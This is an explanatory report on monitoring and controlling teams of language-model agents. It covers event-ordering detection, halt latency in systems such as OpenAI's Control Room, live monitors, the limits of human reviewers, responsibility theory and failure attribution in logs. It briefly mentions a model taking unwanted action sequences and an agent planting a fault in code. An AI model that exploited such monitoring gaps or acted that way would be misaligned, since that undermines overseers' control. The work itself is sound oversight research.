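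Accurate clocks remove much of the uncertainty for language-model agents. Lamport puts the error of a typical crystal clock at about one part in a million, so two such clocks drift apart by at most 0.17 seconds a day, which is small compared with actions that take seconds or minutes. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* develops detection methods that use such clocks and finds them more efficient, under reasonable assumptions, than methods based on the happened-before relation alone.

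But the time of an action doesn't show what the agent knew. If the planner changes a rule at 3:05 and the reviewer approves the code at 3:10, the approval appears to cover the new rule. The vectors would show whether news of the change had reached the reviewer.

### Conditions that are hard or easy to detect

Cooper and Marzullo's method takes time proportional to the number of consistent states, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents, on the order of *kⁿ* for *n* agents with *k* events each. Three agents that take 1,000 actions each have about a billion consistent states if they exchange no messages, compared with 3,001 if they take turns.

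No shortcut is likely to work for every condition. Suppose each of *n* agents turns a switch from off to on once, without sending any messages. All 2ⁿ combinations of switch settings are then consistent states, so checking whether a condition possibly held means checking whether some combination makes a logical formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm that solves every case of it quickly.

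Messages between agents reduce the number of possible states a monitor has to consider. Copying every reply to every agent therefore makes a group chat easier to monitor during a run, even though it makes the chat hard to verify beforehand. When an agent replies only after reading the previous message, there is almost no doubt about the order of events.

Many conditions that overseers care about are easy to detect because they are stable, meaning they stay true once they become true. Examples are a deadlock and a team that has spent more than its budget and can't get the money back. A monitor that adds up the latest spending reports from all the agents may detect the overspending late, but it won't miss it.

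Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) mention another easy class of conditions, for which Garg and Waldecker had found efficient algorithms. These conditions join facts about individual agents with "and", like "the writer has the records open and the reviewer has paused backups". To test for "possibly", the monitor takes the earliest state of each agent in which that agent's part of the condition is true, and compares the states' vectors. If the states are consistent, the condition possibly held. If the reviewer's vector includes more writer events than the writer's state does, the writer's state is too early, and the monitor moves on to the writer's next candidate. It discards each candidate at most once, so the work grows with the length of the log instead of the number of global states. In the example, the monitor finds the answer on the first comparison.

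Stoller and colleagues adapted partial-order reduction, which verifiers use, to check a wider range of conditions. A monitor that checks only simple conditions may lose little when agents work in parallel, as long as it has a complete log.

### What happens during a review or a halt

Detecting a problem during a run is useful only if the overseer can act on it in time. When agents take turns, the program that assigns turns can hold the next one until a check is complete, so the overseer can check the work between any two actions. If the turn order is fixed, the overseer also knows in advance at what point each agent's work will arrive for review, and can treat an action out of turn as a fault. When agents work in parallel, pausing one leaves the rest running.

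If *n* agents each complete an action every *t* seconds, they complete *nD*/*t* actions during a delay of *D* seconds. The table uses *t* = 5.

| Delay | One agent keeps acting | Ten agents keep acting |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 7 | 70 |
| 2 minutes | 24 | 240 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 7,200 |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, for stopping jobs on the company's research computers. The system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and rejects the request. The delay comes from a layer that briefly stores permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control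 Room fails, the software rejects all requests for model output until Control Room is working again.

This design can stop any number of agents in a job, but it works by refusing further output. If an agent has already sent a command to delete a folder, that command could still finish. Limits on what the agents can reach therefore also matter, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes sandboxing among its safeguards.

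Human decisions take longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full time, ten agents working at the assumed speed of one action every five seconds each would complete 7,200 actions in that hour.

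Taking turns reduces these numbers because fewer agents act during the delay, but they fall to zero only if the next agent waits for the check. Without that wait, a team taking turns still completes seven actions in 35 seconds. Parallel agents can also wait for approval before each action, so that no action goes ahead unreviewed.

Approval of parallel actions can also go out of date. Suppose an agent asks to delete an old backup, and a person spends a minute confirming that a newer copy exists. Nine other agents complete 108 actions in that minute, and one of those actions may delete the newer copy. The person would then be approving the first deletion on the basis of a copy that no longer exists. Reviewing the other deletion separately may not help, since a second reviewer could approve it because the old backup is still there.

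Even an automated monitor takes time to react. In Meta, their toolkit for monitoring distributed systems, Cooper and Marzullo found a small but significant delay between detecting a condition and stopping the program. Their remedy was to build the halt into the sensor, so that it stops the program first and reports afterwards. They compare this to connecting a pressure sensor directly to a safety valve. For an agent team, the equivalent is a tool that won't carry out a dangerous command until it has permission.

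### Experiments with live monitors

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether a monitor can detect a failing team early enough to help. They call an agent "rogue" if its mistakes harm the team's performance, whether or not it has bad intentions. In their main test, agents play a detective game, taking turns in a fixed order. In one version, the first agent knows what the culprit looks like and the second has the descriptions of the suspects. The first agent asks questions until it is ready to accuse someone, and the accusation ends the game.

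The monitor examines each agent's chosen action before it takes effect. It measures how uncertain the language model was when it named a suspect, using the probabilities the model gave to alternative words. A small classifier trained on 210 games estimates the chance of success from these measurements and the number of turns so far. If the estimate is too low, the system restarts the game.

When one or two restarts were allowed, the success rate in this version rose by 6.1 percentage points for teams using GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5. In a second version, where all the agents have the same powers and each knows different facts about the culprit, the gains were 4.1, 7.0 and 4.5 points. Further tests by Barbi and colleagues showed that the gains depended on having a strong monitor, which suggests that giving teams a second chance at badly chosen moments would not have helped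 as much.

They also used a fishing game in which agents share a stock of fish that recovers each round if they leave enough. Agents can't put back fish they have taken, so the monitor could only make the team repeat its last discussion. Performance still improved by up to 20%, though the test set had only 20 games.

These results show that live monitoring can improve the work of agents that take turns. Barbi and colleagues didn't test detective teams whose agents act in parallel, so we can't attribute the size of the gains to turn-taking. Their monitor does need the whole game to wait while it decides, which is easy to arrange when agents take turns. In a parallel version, other agents could act on a mistaken message before the restart.

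OpenAI estimated in August that its automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company limits this by running simple detectors on every piece of text a model produces and passing only suspicious cases to investigators that use more computing power.

### One person watching several agents

A person can monitor far fewer agents at once than a program can. Suppose an agent works alone for ten minutes and then needs a two-minute check. One person can keep at most six such agents busy, because each needs two minutes in every twelve. If the six took turns, with each agent starting only after the previous one has been checked, the person would be idle for ten minutes in every twelve. In practice the limit is probably lower than six, because the person also needs time to recall what each agent was doing.

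Requests start to queue well before the person reaches that limit. If requests arrive at random and the time each check takes also varies at random, the average wait before a check begins is

*T* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *T* is the average length of a check and *u* is the fraction of time the person is busy. For two-minute checks, the wait is two minutes when the person is busy half the time and 18 minutes at 90%. The formula overstates the wait for a small team, because agents that are waiting don't send new requests. It does show why adding one more agent to an almost fully occupied overseer can cause long delays.

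Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs to understand what it can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it, as well as having a chance to intervene. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They expect teams of agents to be harder to oversee than single agents, because failures can arise when one agent passes incomplete information to another, even if each agent's own work looks fine.

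In the laboratory studied, researchers run the agents on set tasks and examine the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention when mistakes can be dealt with later, but it doesn't stop a harmful action.

Another option is to use fewer agents. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) presents an economic model in which a supervisor learns more about its agents by putting more effort into monitoring. When conditions change, the supervisor in the model does best by changing the number of agents and leaving their rewards alone. The model assumes identical agents that respond to rewards and penalties, so it offers only loose guidance for language-model teams. Neither Ray's model nor Passi and Singh's fieldwork measures whether people catch more errors when agents take turns, so the advantage of turn-taking for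 human overseers remains a plausible inference.

### Approval only where it matters

A long sequence of actions taken in turn can also overwhelm an overseer. If a job takes 7,200 actions and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 40 hours, whether the agents act in parallel or in turn. Turn-taking only spreads the same work over a longer run. A tired reviewer may start approving every action without checking it.

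Passi and Singh describe the same conflict. Agents lose much of their practical value if people must review every action, but if people have too little visibility or control, they can't meaningfully oversee the agents. Better agents may make the problem worse, since people become complacent when a system is nearly always right. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the reviewer approves 999 acceptable actions for every one that needs stopping.

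A more practical rule is to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or deleting the last copy of a file. If these make up 1% of the 7,200 actions, the person makes 72 decisions, which take 24 minutes at the same speed. The agents can do the rest of their work in parallel. CoAgent already holds such actions back, but it waits for other agents to finish rather than for a person to approve.

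The system can keep an approval from going out of date by using a barrier, a point where all the agents stop until the overseer lets them continue. The overseer then sees one definite state, as with turn-taking. But every agent has to wait for the slowest one to arrive and for the review to end. If all ten agents stopped for each of the 72 decisions, each would lose at least 24 minutes.

Cooper and Marzullo's third method suggests a barrier that makes fewer agents wait. It detects whether a condition holds *currently* by making an agent notify the monitor and wait before any action that could make the condition false. The monitor collects the reports still on their way from the other agents and checks the condition before letting the waiting agent continue. Agents whose actions can't make the condition false don't have to wait. In the backup example, an overseer could make any agent about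 to delete or change the newer copy wait while a person considers deleting the old one, and let the other agents carry on. This takes little computation, but Cooper and Marzullo warn that blocking can change a system's behaviour, for example if some agents treat a long silence as a failure.

Selective approval also depends on a correct list of irreversible actions. Reading a private file changes nothing on the computer, but if an agent then sends the contents to an outsider, the disclosure cannot be undone. A series of steps may also have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports such sequences from a model that worked alone for long periods. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the full record of the work and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. In a replay of a small set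 of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only some of low severity.

In a team, the steps of a harmful sequence may be spread over several agents, so a monitor like this would have to read all their logs together. If the agents take turns, the combined log is already in order. If they run in parallel, the builder has to record each agent's messages and reads, with vector clocks or an equivalent, for the monitor to determine which steps depended on which.

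## Who is responsible when agents act in order or together

If a harmful action gets past the monitor, the overseer has to decide which agent to repair or remove. A complete log may not be enough to decide this, because it records what each agent did, and blame also depends on what each agent could have done instead. Researchers in logic and game theory have formalized that question, and the answer can change when the same agents make the same choices in a different order.

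### Could the agent have done otherwise?

The usual starting point is the principle of alternative possibilities, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969. It holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, like several other recent AI papers, read "could have done otherwise" strategically, to mean that the agent had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. If an agent had such an action and the bad outcome occurred, it is *counterfactually responsible*.

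When agents act in turn, the earlier choices are already fixed, so a preventive action only has to work against what comes later. Let γ be true if the agents' choices *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ lead to an acceptable outcome. The agent in position *i* is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action *t* such that

γ(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁, *t*, *x*ᵢ₊₁, …, *x*ₙ)

is true for every choice of *x*ᵢ₊₁, …, *x*ₙ that the later agents could make. In a simultaneous round, *t* has to work against every combination of the others' choices.

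A *responsibility gap* is a bad outcome for which no single agent is responsible, and *diffusion of responsibility* is one for which more than one agent is. Jiang and Naumov treat both as design faults. They warn that diffusion doesn't necessarily increase accountability, because each party can blame the other or rely on the other to step in.

Philosophers also use "responsibility gap" for harm done by something that isn't a moral agent, such as an animal or, arguably, an AI system. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, separate that meaning from the one used here, which is about how a group reaches its decisions. An overseer can apply the strategic definition to software without deciding whether software can be morally guilty. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, an artificial agent's legal and moral responsibility should probably pass to its owners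 and manufacturers.

### Three costumes

Jiang and Naumov's main example is a dance competition. Ann, Bob and Charles form a team, and each has a red, a white and a blue costume. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man in matching colours must represent the team. The team therefore qualifies if Ann's colour matches Bob's or Charles's.

Suppose they choose simultaneously, and Ann wears red, Bob white and Charles blue. The judges disqualify them because neither man matches Ann. Ann could not have guaranteed a match, because both men might have avoided whichever colour she picked. Neither man could have guaranteed one either, because Ann might have chosen a different colour from his and the other man might not have matched her. Nobody is therefore responsible. The same is true for all 12 of the 27 possible combinations that lead to disqualification.

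Now suppose they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, and each sees the earlier choices. Bob and Charles are both responsible because each saw Ann's red costume and could have worn red. Ann is not responsible because the men were free to avoid her colour. If the order is Bob, Charles, Ann, only Ann is responsible, because she can always copy one of the men, while neither of them can guarantee a match.

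| Order of choice | Responsible for a disqualification |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Nobody |
| Ann first, then the men in either order | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Charles, Ann, Bob | Ann and Bob |
| The men first in either order, then Ann | Ann |

All six turn orders close the responsibility gap, but only two of them leave a single agent responsible. A software team would face the same problem if one agent's output format had to match that of at least one of two others. To get a clear answer about blame, the team would have to make the three agents take turns and also put the right agent last.

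### Why an order adds responsibility

An action that prevents a bad outcome whatever the other agents do will also prevent it after some of them have acted. So an agent that is responsible when everyone chooses simultaneously is also responsible when they make the same choices one after another, in any order. But an agent can be responsible only because it acted later, since seeing earlier moves can give it more ways to prevent the outcome. For example, wearing red protects Bob if he has already seen Ann in red, but not if she could still wear any colour.

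Whether an agent is responsible for a given set of choices depends only on which agents went before it. The first agent chooses without seeing any other choice, so it is responsible exactly when it would have been in a simultaneous round. The last agent has seen all the other choices, so it is responsible whenever it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently. Moving Ann from first to last makes her responsible, and it excuses the men because they now choose without knowing her colour.

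Making agents act in order can't remove diffusion of responsibility that already exists when they act simultaneously. In an example that Jiang and Naumov take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. If both pollute it simultaneously, both are responsible, because each could have saved the fish by not polluting. The argument above shows that both remain responsible whichever factory goes first.

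The clemency case comes from Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*. In many US states, a governor can grant clemency only with the support of a state board. Jiang and Naumov imagine that both refuse to spare a prisoner on death row who later turns out to be innocent. If the two decide at the same time, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. In practice the board decides first. If it refuses, the governor isn't responsible, because he or she has no power to act. But the board isn't responsible either, because the governor, who never got to decide, might have refused anyway.

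The order does help in one situation. If the board supports clemency and the governor refuses, the governor could have saved the prisoner and is responsible. Reversing the order only swaps the two roles.

The good outcome in the clemency case and the bad outcome in the pollution case each require two agents. Safety rules often deliberately require two agents for a dangerous step. Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles, in which the President gives the order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped the launch. Removing two of the three vetoes would leave one person clearly responsible but make an unwanted launch more likely. A software release can have the same structure if it needs both sound-looking code from the writer and approval from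 the reviewer. In such cases, diffusion of responsibility is a side effect of a useful safeguard, and redesigning the team just to remove it would be a mistake.

### Checking for gaps and diffusion in advance

A verifier could look for gaps and diffusion before the agents run. This is easy with a complete decision tree, and Shi found that a gap can be detected in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But a full table of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents. A short logical formula can often describe the same outcomes, so Jiang and Naumov measured the difficulty against its length, for agents that each act once in a fixed order.

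Checking that a system has no diffusion is Π₂-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Π₂. Problems in this class have the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that some easily checked condition holds?" To rule out diffusion, the verifier has to consider every bad combination of choices, every pair of agents, and everything those two might have done instead. In each case, it checks whether later agents could still have produced a bad outcome despite what at least one of the two did instead.

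Checking that a system has no gaps is Π₃-complete, which adds another layer. For every bad combination, the verifier must check whether some agent has an action that works for every later move. Researchers generally believe that each extra layer makes the worst cases harder.

Surprisingly, checking for both faults together is only Π₂-complete. For every bad outcome to have exactly one responsible agent, the first agent that can guarantee a good outcome must also make a move that decides whether the outcome is good or bad, whatever later agents do. Otherwise, some later agent could share the responsibility. The verifier doesn't need the third layer to check that later moves make no difference.

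A single simultaneous round is easier to check for responsibility gaps than a fixed turn order. Agents don't see each other's choices in such a round, so whether one of them has a sure way to prevent the bad outcome doesn't depend on what the others chose. The verifier only has to check whether the bad outcome is impossible or some agent has an action that prevents it whatever the others do. This check has one fewer layer than the check for a fixed order.

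These are worst-case results about large systems with compact descriptions. For three agents with ten options each, a program can check all 1,000 combinations almost instantly, but it is harder to decide which options a language model really has.

### Dictators and elected dictators

When one agent decides everything, there is neither a responsibility gap nor diffusion of responsibility. Naumov and Tao asked how far a group can move away from that arrangement without creating a gap. They considered yes-or-no decisions that may take several steps, where agents see all earlier steps but may act simultaneously within a step. An agent is a *dictator* at a point in the process if, from there, it can guarantee either a yes or a no, whichever it chooses. A process is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible run reaches a point where some agent is a dictator, though it may be a different agent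 in different runs.

They proved that a process has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. One direction is immediate, since a dictator could always have brought about the opposite result. For the other, the argument can be put like this:

1. Take a run without a dictator, and find the first point at which some agent, say the planner, can guarantee one of the results, say yes. If there is no such point, nobody is responsible for how the run ends.
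2. The planner can't also guarantee a no, because then it would be a dictator. Nobody else can guarantee a no while the planner can guarantee a yes.
3. Let the planner play for a yes. The others can always respond in a way that doesn't give the planner the power to guarantee a no. If every response gave it that power, it would have had the power already.
4. The run ends in a yes, and at no point could anyone have guaranteed a no. Nobody is responsible for the yes, so the process has a gap.

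A dean who can either decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three is a dictator in this sense. The committee votes by paper ballot, so no member can guarantee either result. The dean stays responsible even after delegating, because the dean could have decided the other way. Likewise, an orchestrator that could have made a decision itself remains responsible if it hands the decision to a vote among its agents. A manager that hears every agent and then gives one of them the final say creates an elected dictatorship.

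Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved a companion result for turn-taking in which everyone sees all earlier moves. A process without diffusion of responsibility must have a dictator from the start if there are two agents, and must be an elected dictatorship if there are more. However, a process with a dictator can still diffuse responsibility. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Congress is a dictator in their model because it can drop the bill at the outset or force it through, but both parties are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have made it law.

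A majority vote by paper ballot has neither a dictator nor diffusion of responsibility, so the theorem about diffusion does not apply to simultaneous voting. But with three or more voters, there is no diffusion only because no voter can guarantee any result. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for any result.

These theorems cover every result, good or bad, so they are less discouraging for oversight than they sound. If one factory refrains from polluting, Naumov and Tao count it as a gap that nobody is responsible for the fish surviving, but an overseer who cares only about preventing fish deaths can ignore it. Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes and conclude that many different systems have neither gaps nor diffusion. The theorem about gaps also fails once there are three possible results. Naumov and Tao give a process with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe"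 in which one agent can block any particular answer, though no agent can choose one.

### Who departed from the plan

Sometimes an overseer knows what every agent was supposed to do and wants to find out which one deviated. In their work on equilibria, Bouyer and colleagues define a set of suspects for this purpose. Given the planned joint action and the state that followed, a suspect is any agent that could have produced that state by changing only its own action. All agents are suspects as long as everything goes to plan. Over several steps, an agent remains a suspect only if it was one at every step.

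Suppose agents A and B are tidying a shared storage folder that contains the only backup of a database. Each can keep the backup or delete it, and the plan is for both to keep it. They act at the same time, and the backup disappears. The log records only the state of the folder after each round. Either agent could have caused this alone, so both are suspects.

If A and B take turns and the log records the folder after each turn, the log shows that the backup was there after A's turn and gone after B's, so B deleted it. Bouyer and colleagues point out that in a turn-based game there is only ever one suspect when somebody departs from the plan, because only one agent could have acted on that turn.

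The list of suspects can also narrow over successive rounds of simultaneous play. If the billing records change against the plan in the next round, and only A has access to them, then A is the only agent that was a suspect in both rounds. If a single agent is at fault, it must be A. If no agent had been a suspect in both rounds, at least two must have departed from the plan.

The advantage of turns here comes from what the overseer can see. If the overseer looks at the folder only after both turns, both agents remain suspects. If the log records each agent's commands, the overseer can identify B from its delete command, even when the agents act simultaneously. Bouyer and colleagues acknowledge that visible actions make the problem almost as simple as turns do.

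Their method assumes that the plan contains no random choices. If the plan tells an agent to pick files at random, a strange pick may just be chance. *Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby and colleagues, 2022) showed that an outsider who sees every move can still find a single cheat. In one example, a counter starts at 10, and Alice and Bob take turns tossing a coin to move it one step left or right. With fair tosses, the counter is certain to reach zero eventually. If it never does, somebody has cheated, perhaps by reacting to the other's tosses so that heads and tails still balance. An honest toss increases the square of the counter's position by 1 on average, so the cheat has to keep pulling the counter back to avoid an obvious drift. A statistical test can detect this.

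The general theorem covers simultaneous moves as well as turns. If *n* players who follow the rules miss their target with probability below ε, there is a way to assign blame that accuses an innocent player with probability at most 2√((*n* − 1)ε). For two agents, the limit is 2% if they miss one time in 10,000 and 20% if they miss one time in 100, and 20% is too high to act on without other evidence. The proof doesn't provide a practical test for every case, and the overseer has to know the probabilities each agent was meant to use, which nobody knows for a team of language models instructed in ordinary English.

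Agents have a harder time identifying a deviator themselves. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, asked whether the remaining agents can always reach common knowledge of who departed from the plan. No algorithm can answer this for every system whose overall state is hidden from the agents, but one exists for systems where agents can see the state but not each other's actions. In a network where agents see only their neighbours' signals, at least two witnesses must notice any deviation, and the news must reach everyone else by at least two separate routes, because a single accuser could be the one at fault.

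### What the strategic definition gets wrong

The missing backup also shows a weakness in counterfactual responsibility. Suppose the log does show that B deleted the backup and A kept it. Whether they acted simultaneously or B went first, B is not counterfactually responsible, because A might have deleted the backup anyway. The definition therefore leaves a gap even when the overseer knows exactly which agent destroyed the data. The case has the same structure as clemency, since the backup survives only if both agents keep it.

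Frankfurt stated the principle of alternative possibilities to argue against it. In his best-known counterexample, a man does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone else will make him do it if he hesitates. He couldn't have avoided doing it, but he still seems responsible. The board that refuses clemency is in a similar position, except that nobody knows whether the governor would have refused.

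Another tradition holds agents responsible for what they *see to*, or make certain. If the board and the governor refuse clemency simultaneously, each refusal guarantees the execution, so both are responsible. In Shi's adaptation for agents that act in turn, an agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and took the step that finally ruled out every other outcome. If the board refuses first, it alone is responsible. The governor might have intended to refuse too, but Shi argues that blaming someone for a plan they never carried out would be punishing a thoughtcrime.

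On this view, taking turns makes blame clearer. Only one step in a run can remove the last chance of a different outcome, so at most one agent is responsible for seeing to it. In the backup case, that agent is B. But the view fails in the pollution case. Although the second factory removes the fish's last chance of survival, it couldn't have guaranteed their death from the start, so neither factory is responsible. The two kinds of responsibility cover each other's gaps in these examples, but not in every case. Shi found that closing the remaining gaps requires also counting responsibility for another agent's responsibility, to a sufficiently high order. It isn't clear how an overseer could use this higher-order responsibility.

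Counterfactual responsibility also tends to fall on whoever moves last. Suppose a writer deliberately plants a fault, and the reviewer, who goes second, releases the code unchanged. If the reviewer can only release or reject code, both are responsible, because the writer could have written sound code and the reviewer could have rejected the faulty code. If the reviewer can also edit the code, the writer can no longer guarantee a sound release, because the reviewer could add a fault of its own. Only the reviewer is then responsible, even though the writer planted the fault. Moving second helps a reviewer catch faults, but under this definition it also makes the reviewer responsible for every fault it could have stopped.

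The definition of responsibility does not depend on an agent's duties. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop in time. In their analysis, only the uncle is responsible, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could not have prevented it. They note that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known about the lorry's inertia. Even so, few people would say that the fault was his alone. Similarly, an AI agent that follows its instructions exactly can be responsible under this definition even when its builder is the one who ought to change the instructions.

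Responsibility also depends on what an agent knew. In their paper on gaps, Naumov and Tao describe Alice holding a long and a short straw while Bob picks one. Bob moves second, and one of the two straws would have given him the result he wanted, so the basic definition makes him responsible for the wrong pick. They consider this unacceptable and propose that an agent must also have known which action would work. Under that rule, a later turn adds responsibility only if the agent could see the earlier moves. If those moves are hidden, blame works much as it does in a simultaneous round. The knowledge requirement also loosens the link between gaps and elected dictatorships, and the systems without gaps lie between a stricter and a weaker version of elected dictatorship.

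For language models, the requirement that the agent could have recognised the fault is probably essential. A reviewer that can type "reject" can always stop a bad release, so without this requirement it would be responsible for every bad release it approved, including those with faults no model could find.

### Causes and shares

Under counterfactual responsibility, a preventive action has to work whatever the other agents do. *Actual causation*, which Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, instead starts from what the others did. Roughly, an action is a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held as they actually were. If no single change is enough, several actions can form a cause together.

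Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility among agents using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result fairly. The analyst fixes the agents' actual behaviour one agent at a time, assuming that those whose behaviour is not yet fixed do as much as possible to prevent the bad outcome. An agent's share is the increase in the probability of that outcome when its own behaviour is fixed, averaged over all orders in which the analyst could proceed.

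In one example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash only if both fail to stop, so the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both had braked. It would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked and 0.6 if only the second had.

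| Order in which the analyst fixes behaviour | Charge to first car | Charge to second car |
|---|---|---|
| First car, then second | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Second car, then first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The strict strategic definition would leave a gap, because neither car could have guaranteed safety on an icy road.

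The calculation averages over every order in which the analyst could list the agents, regardless of the order in which they acted, so no agent gets a larger share of the blame just for being listed last. The analyst can therefore divide the blame even if the agents didn't take turns. For ten agents, the calculation needs a probability for each of 1,024 groups, and each probability requires working out the best that the remaining agents could have done.

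Applied to the earlier cases, with all choices made simultaneously, the accounts disagree as follows.

| Case | Counterfactual responsibility | Actual causes | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costumes in three different colours | Nobody | All three choices | One third each |
| Board and governor both refuse | Nobody | The two refusals together | One half each |
| Both factories pollute | Both | Both factories' choices | One half each |
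| B deletes the backup, A keeps it | Nobody | B's deletion | All to B |

Actual causation and Shapley shares both give the natural answer in the backup case, even though A and B acted together. Shapley shares always assign blame to some agent when the agents could have avoided the outcome. But the shares are the same in the clemency and pollution cases, although a single agent could have prevented the harm in only one of them. An overseer also can't work out from the shares which agent to repair, because when two agents each have half the blame, fixing either one may be enough, or both may need fixing.

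Taking turns complicates actual causation because, if an early agent had acted differently, later agents would have seen it and might have reacted. The analyst therefore needs to know what they would have done. With language-model agents, the analyst can change one step and rerun the rest. The search for decisive errors in real logs relies on the same idea.

### Apportioning fault in law

Lawyers face a similar problem when the agents in a team come from different companies. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website in 2026, argues that lawmakers have written rules with a single agent in mind. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't specify how to divide liability among three companies whose agents caused the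 harm together.

Older doctrines also fit poorly. The rules on defective components are based on a manufacturer choosing the parts in advance, but an orchestrator may choose its specialist agents during the run. Courts can divide fault among wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed, and Srinivasan reports that most systems keep no adequate record of what passed between agents. She proposes that regulators require a verifiable identity for every agent and a log of every handoff that records the instructions, the output and each agent's developer.

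She lists three options for dividing the liability. Each company could be liable for the whole loss, each could pay in proportion to its fault, or the orchestrator's developer could be presumed primarily responsible unless it shows otherwise. The third option resembles the case of the dean, who remains responsible after delegating. None of the three requires the agents to take turns, but dividing the loss by fault depends on a record of who passed what to whom.

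## Finding the faulty agent in the logs of language-model teams

A record of every handoff helps assign blame only if someone can find the mistake in it. The log of a failed run may contain a hundred steps of plausible text and take a developer tens of minutes to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read it instead. In automated failure attribution, a program receives the log and identifies the agent and the step that caused the failure.

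### The earliest decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A decisive error is a step in a failed run whose correction would have turned the failure into success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one, let the run continue from there, and call the new run τ′. Then

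Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0, and Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0 otherwise.

A run can have several decisive errors. The attribution program must identify the earliest, the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which Δ = 1. The definition of a decisive error depends only on what the other agents would actually have done after the correction, whereas counterfactual responsibility requires an action that works whatever they do.

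Suppose the team that removes duplicate customer records leaves the following log. The run failed because the finished program merges the records of married couples who share an email address.

| Step | What happened | If the agent had acted correctly | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner defines duplicates as records with the same email address | The writer codes a better rule and the program works | 1 |
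| 2 | Writer codes the rule but gives the file the wrong name | The program still merges couples | 0 |
| 3 | Writer corrects the file name | Nothing to correct | 0 |
| 4 | Reviewer tests the program, overlooks a merged couple and approves | The manager sends the work back and the planner changes the rule | 1 |
| 5 | Manager releases the approved program | Nothing to correct | 0 |

Steps 1 and 4 are both decisive, and step 1 is earlier, so the planner gets the blame. Step 2 contains a mistake that did not affect the outcome. Step 4 is decisive only because the manager can reopen the work. If a fixed turn order gave the planner no second turn, a correct review would come too late to save the run.

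*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Under that definition the reviewer would be to blame, because an error isn't yet fatal if a later agent has the job of catching it. Both answers are useful, since the planner's rule needs changing and the reviewer missed a fault. But a program's answer can be right under one definition and wrong under the other, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

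In Chen and colleagues' formal version, failure is inevitable when every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this would push blame towards the end of the run, because a capable agent could nearly always have rescued the work at a late stage. They avoid this by considering only rescues by agents whose role includes the check.

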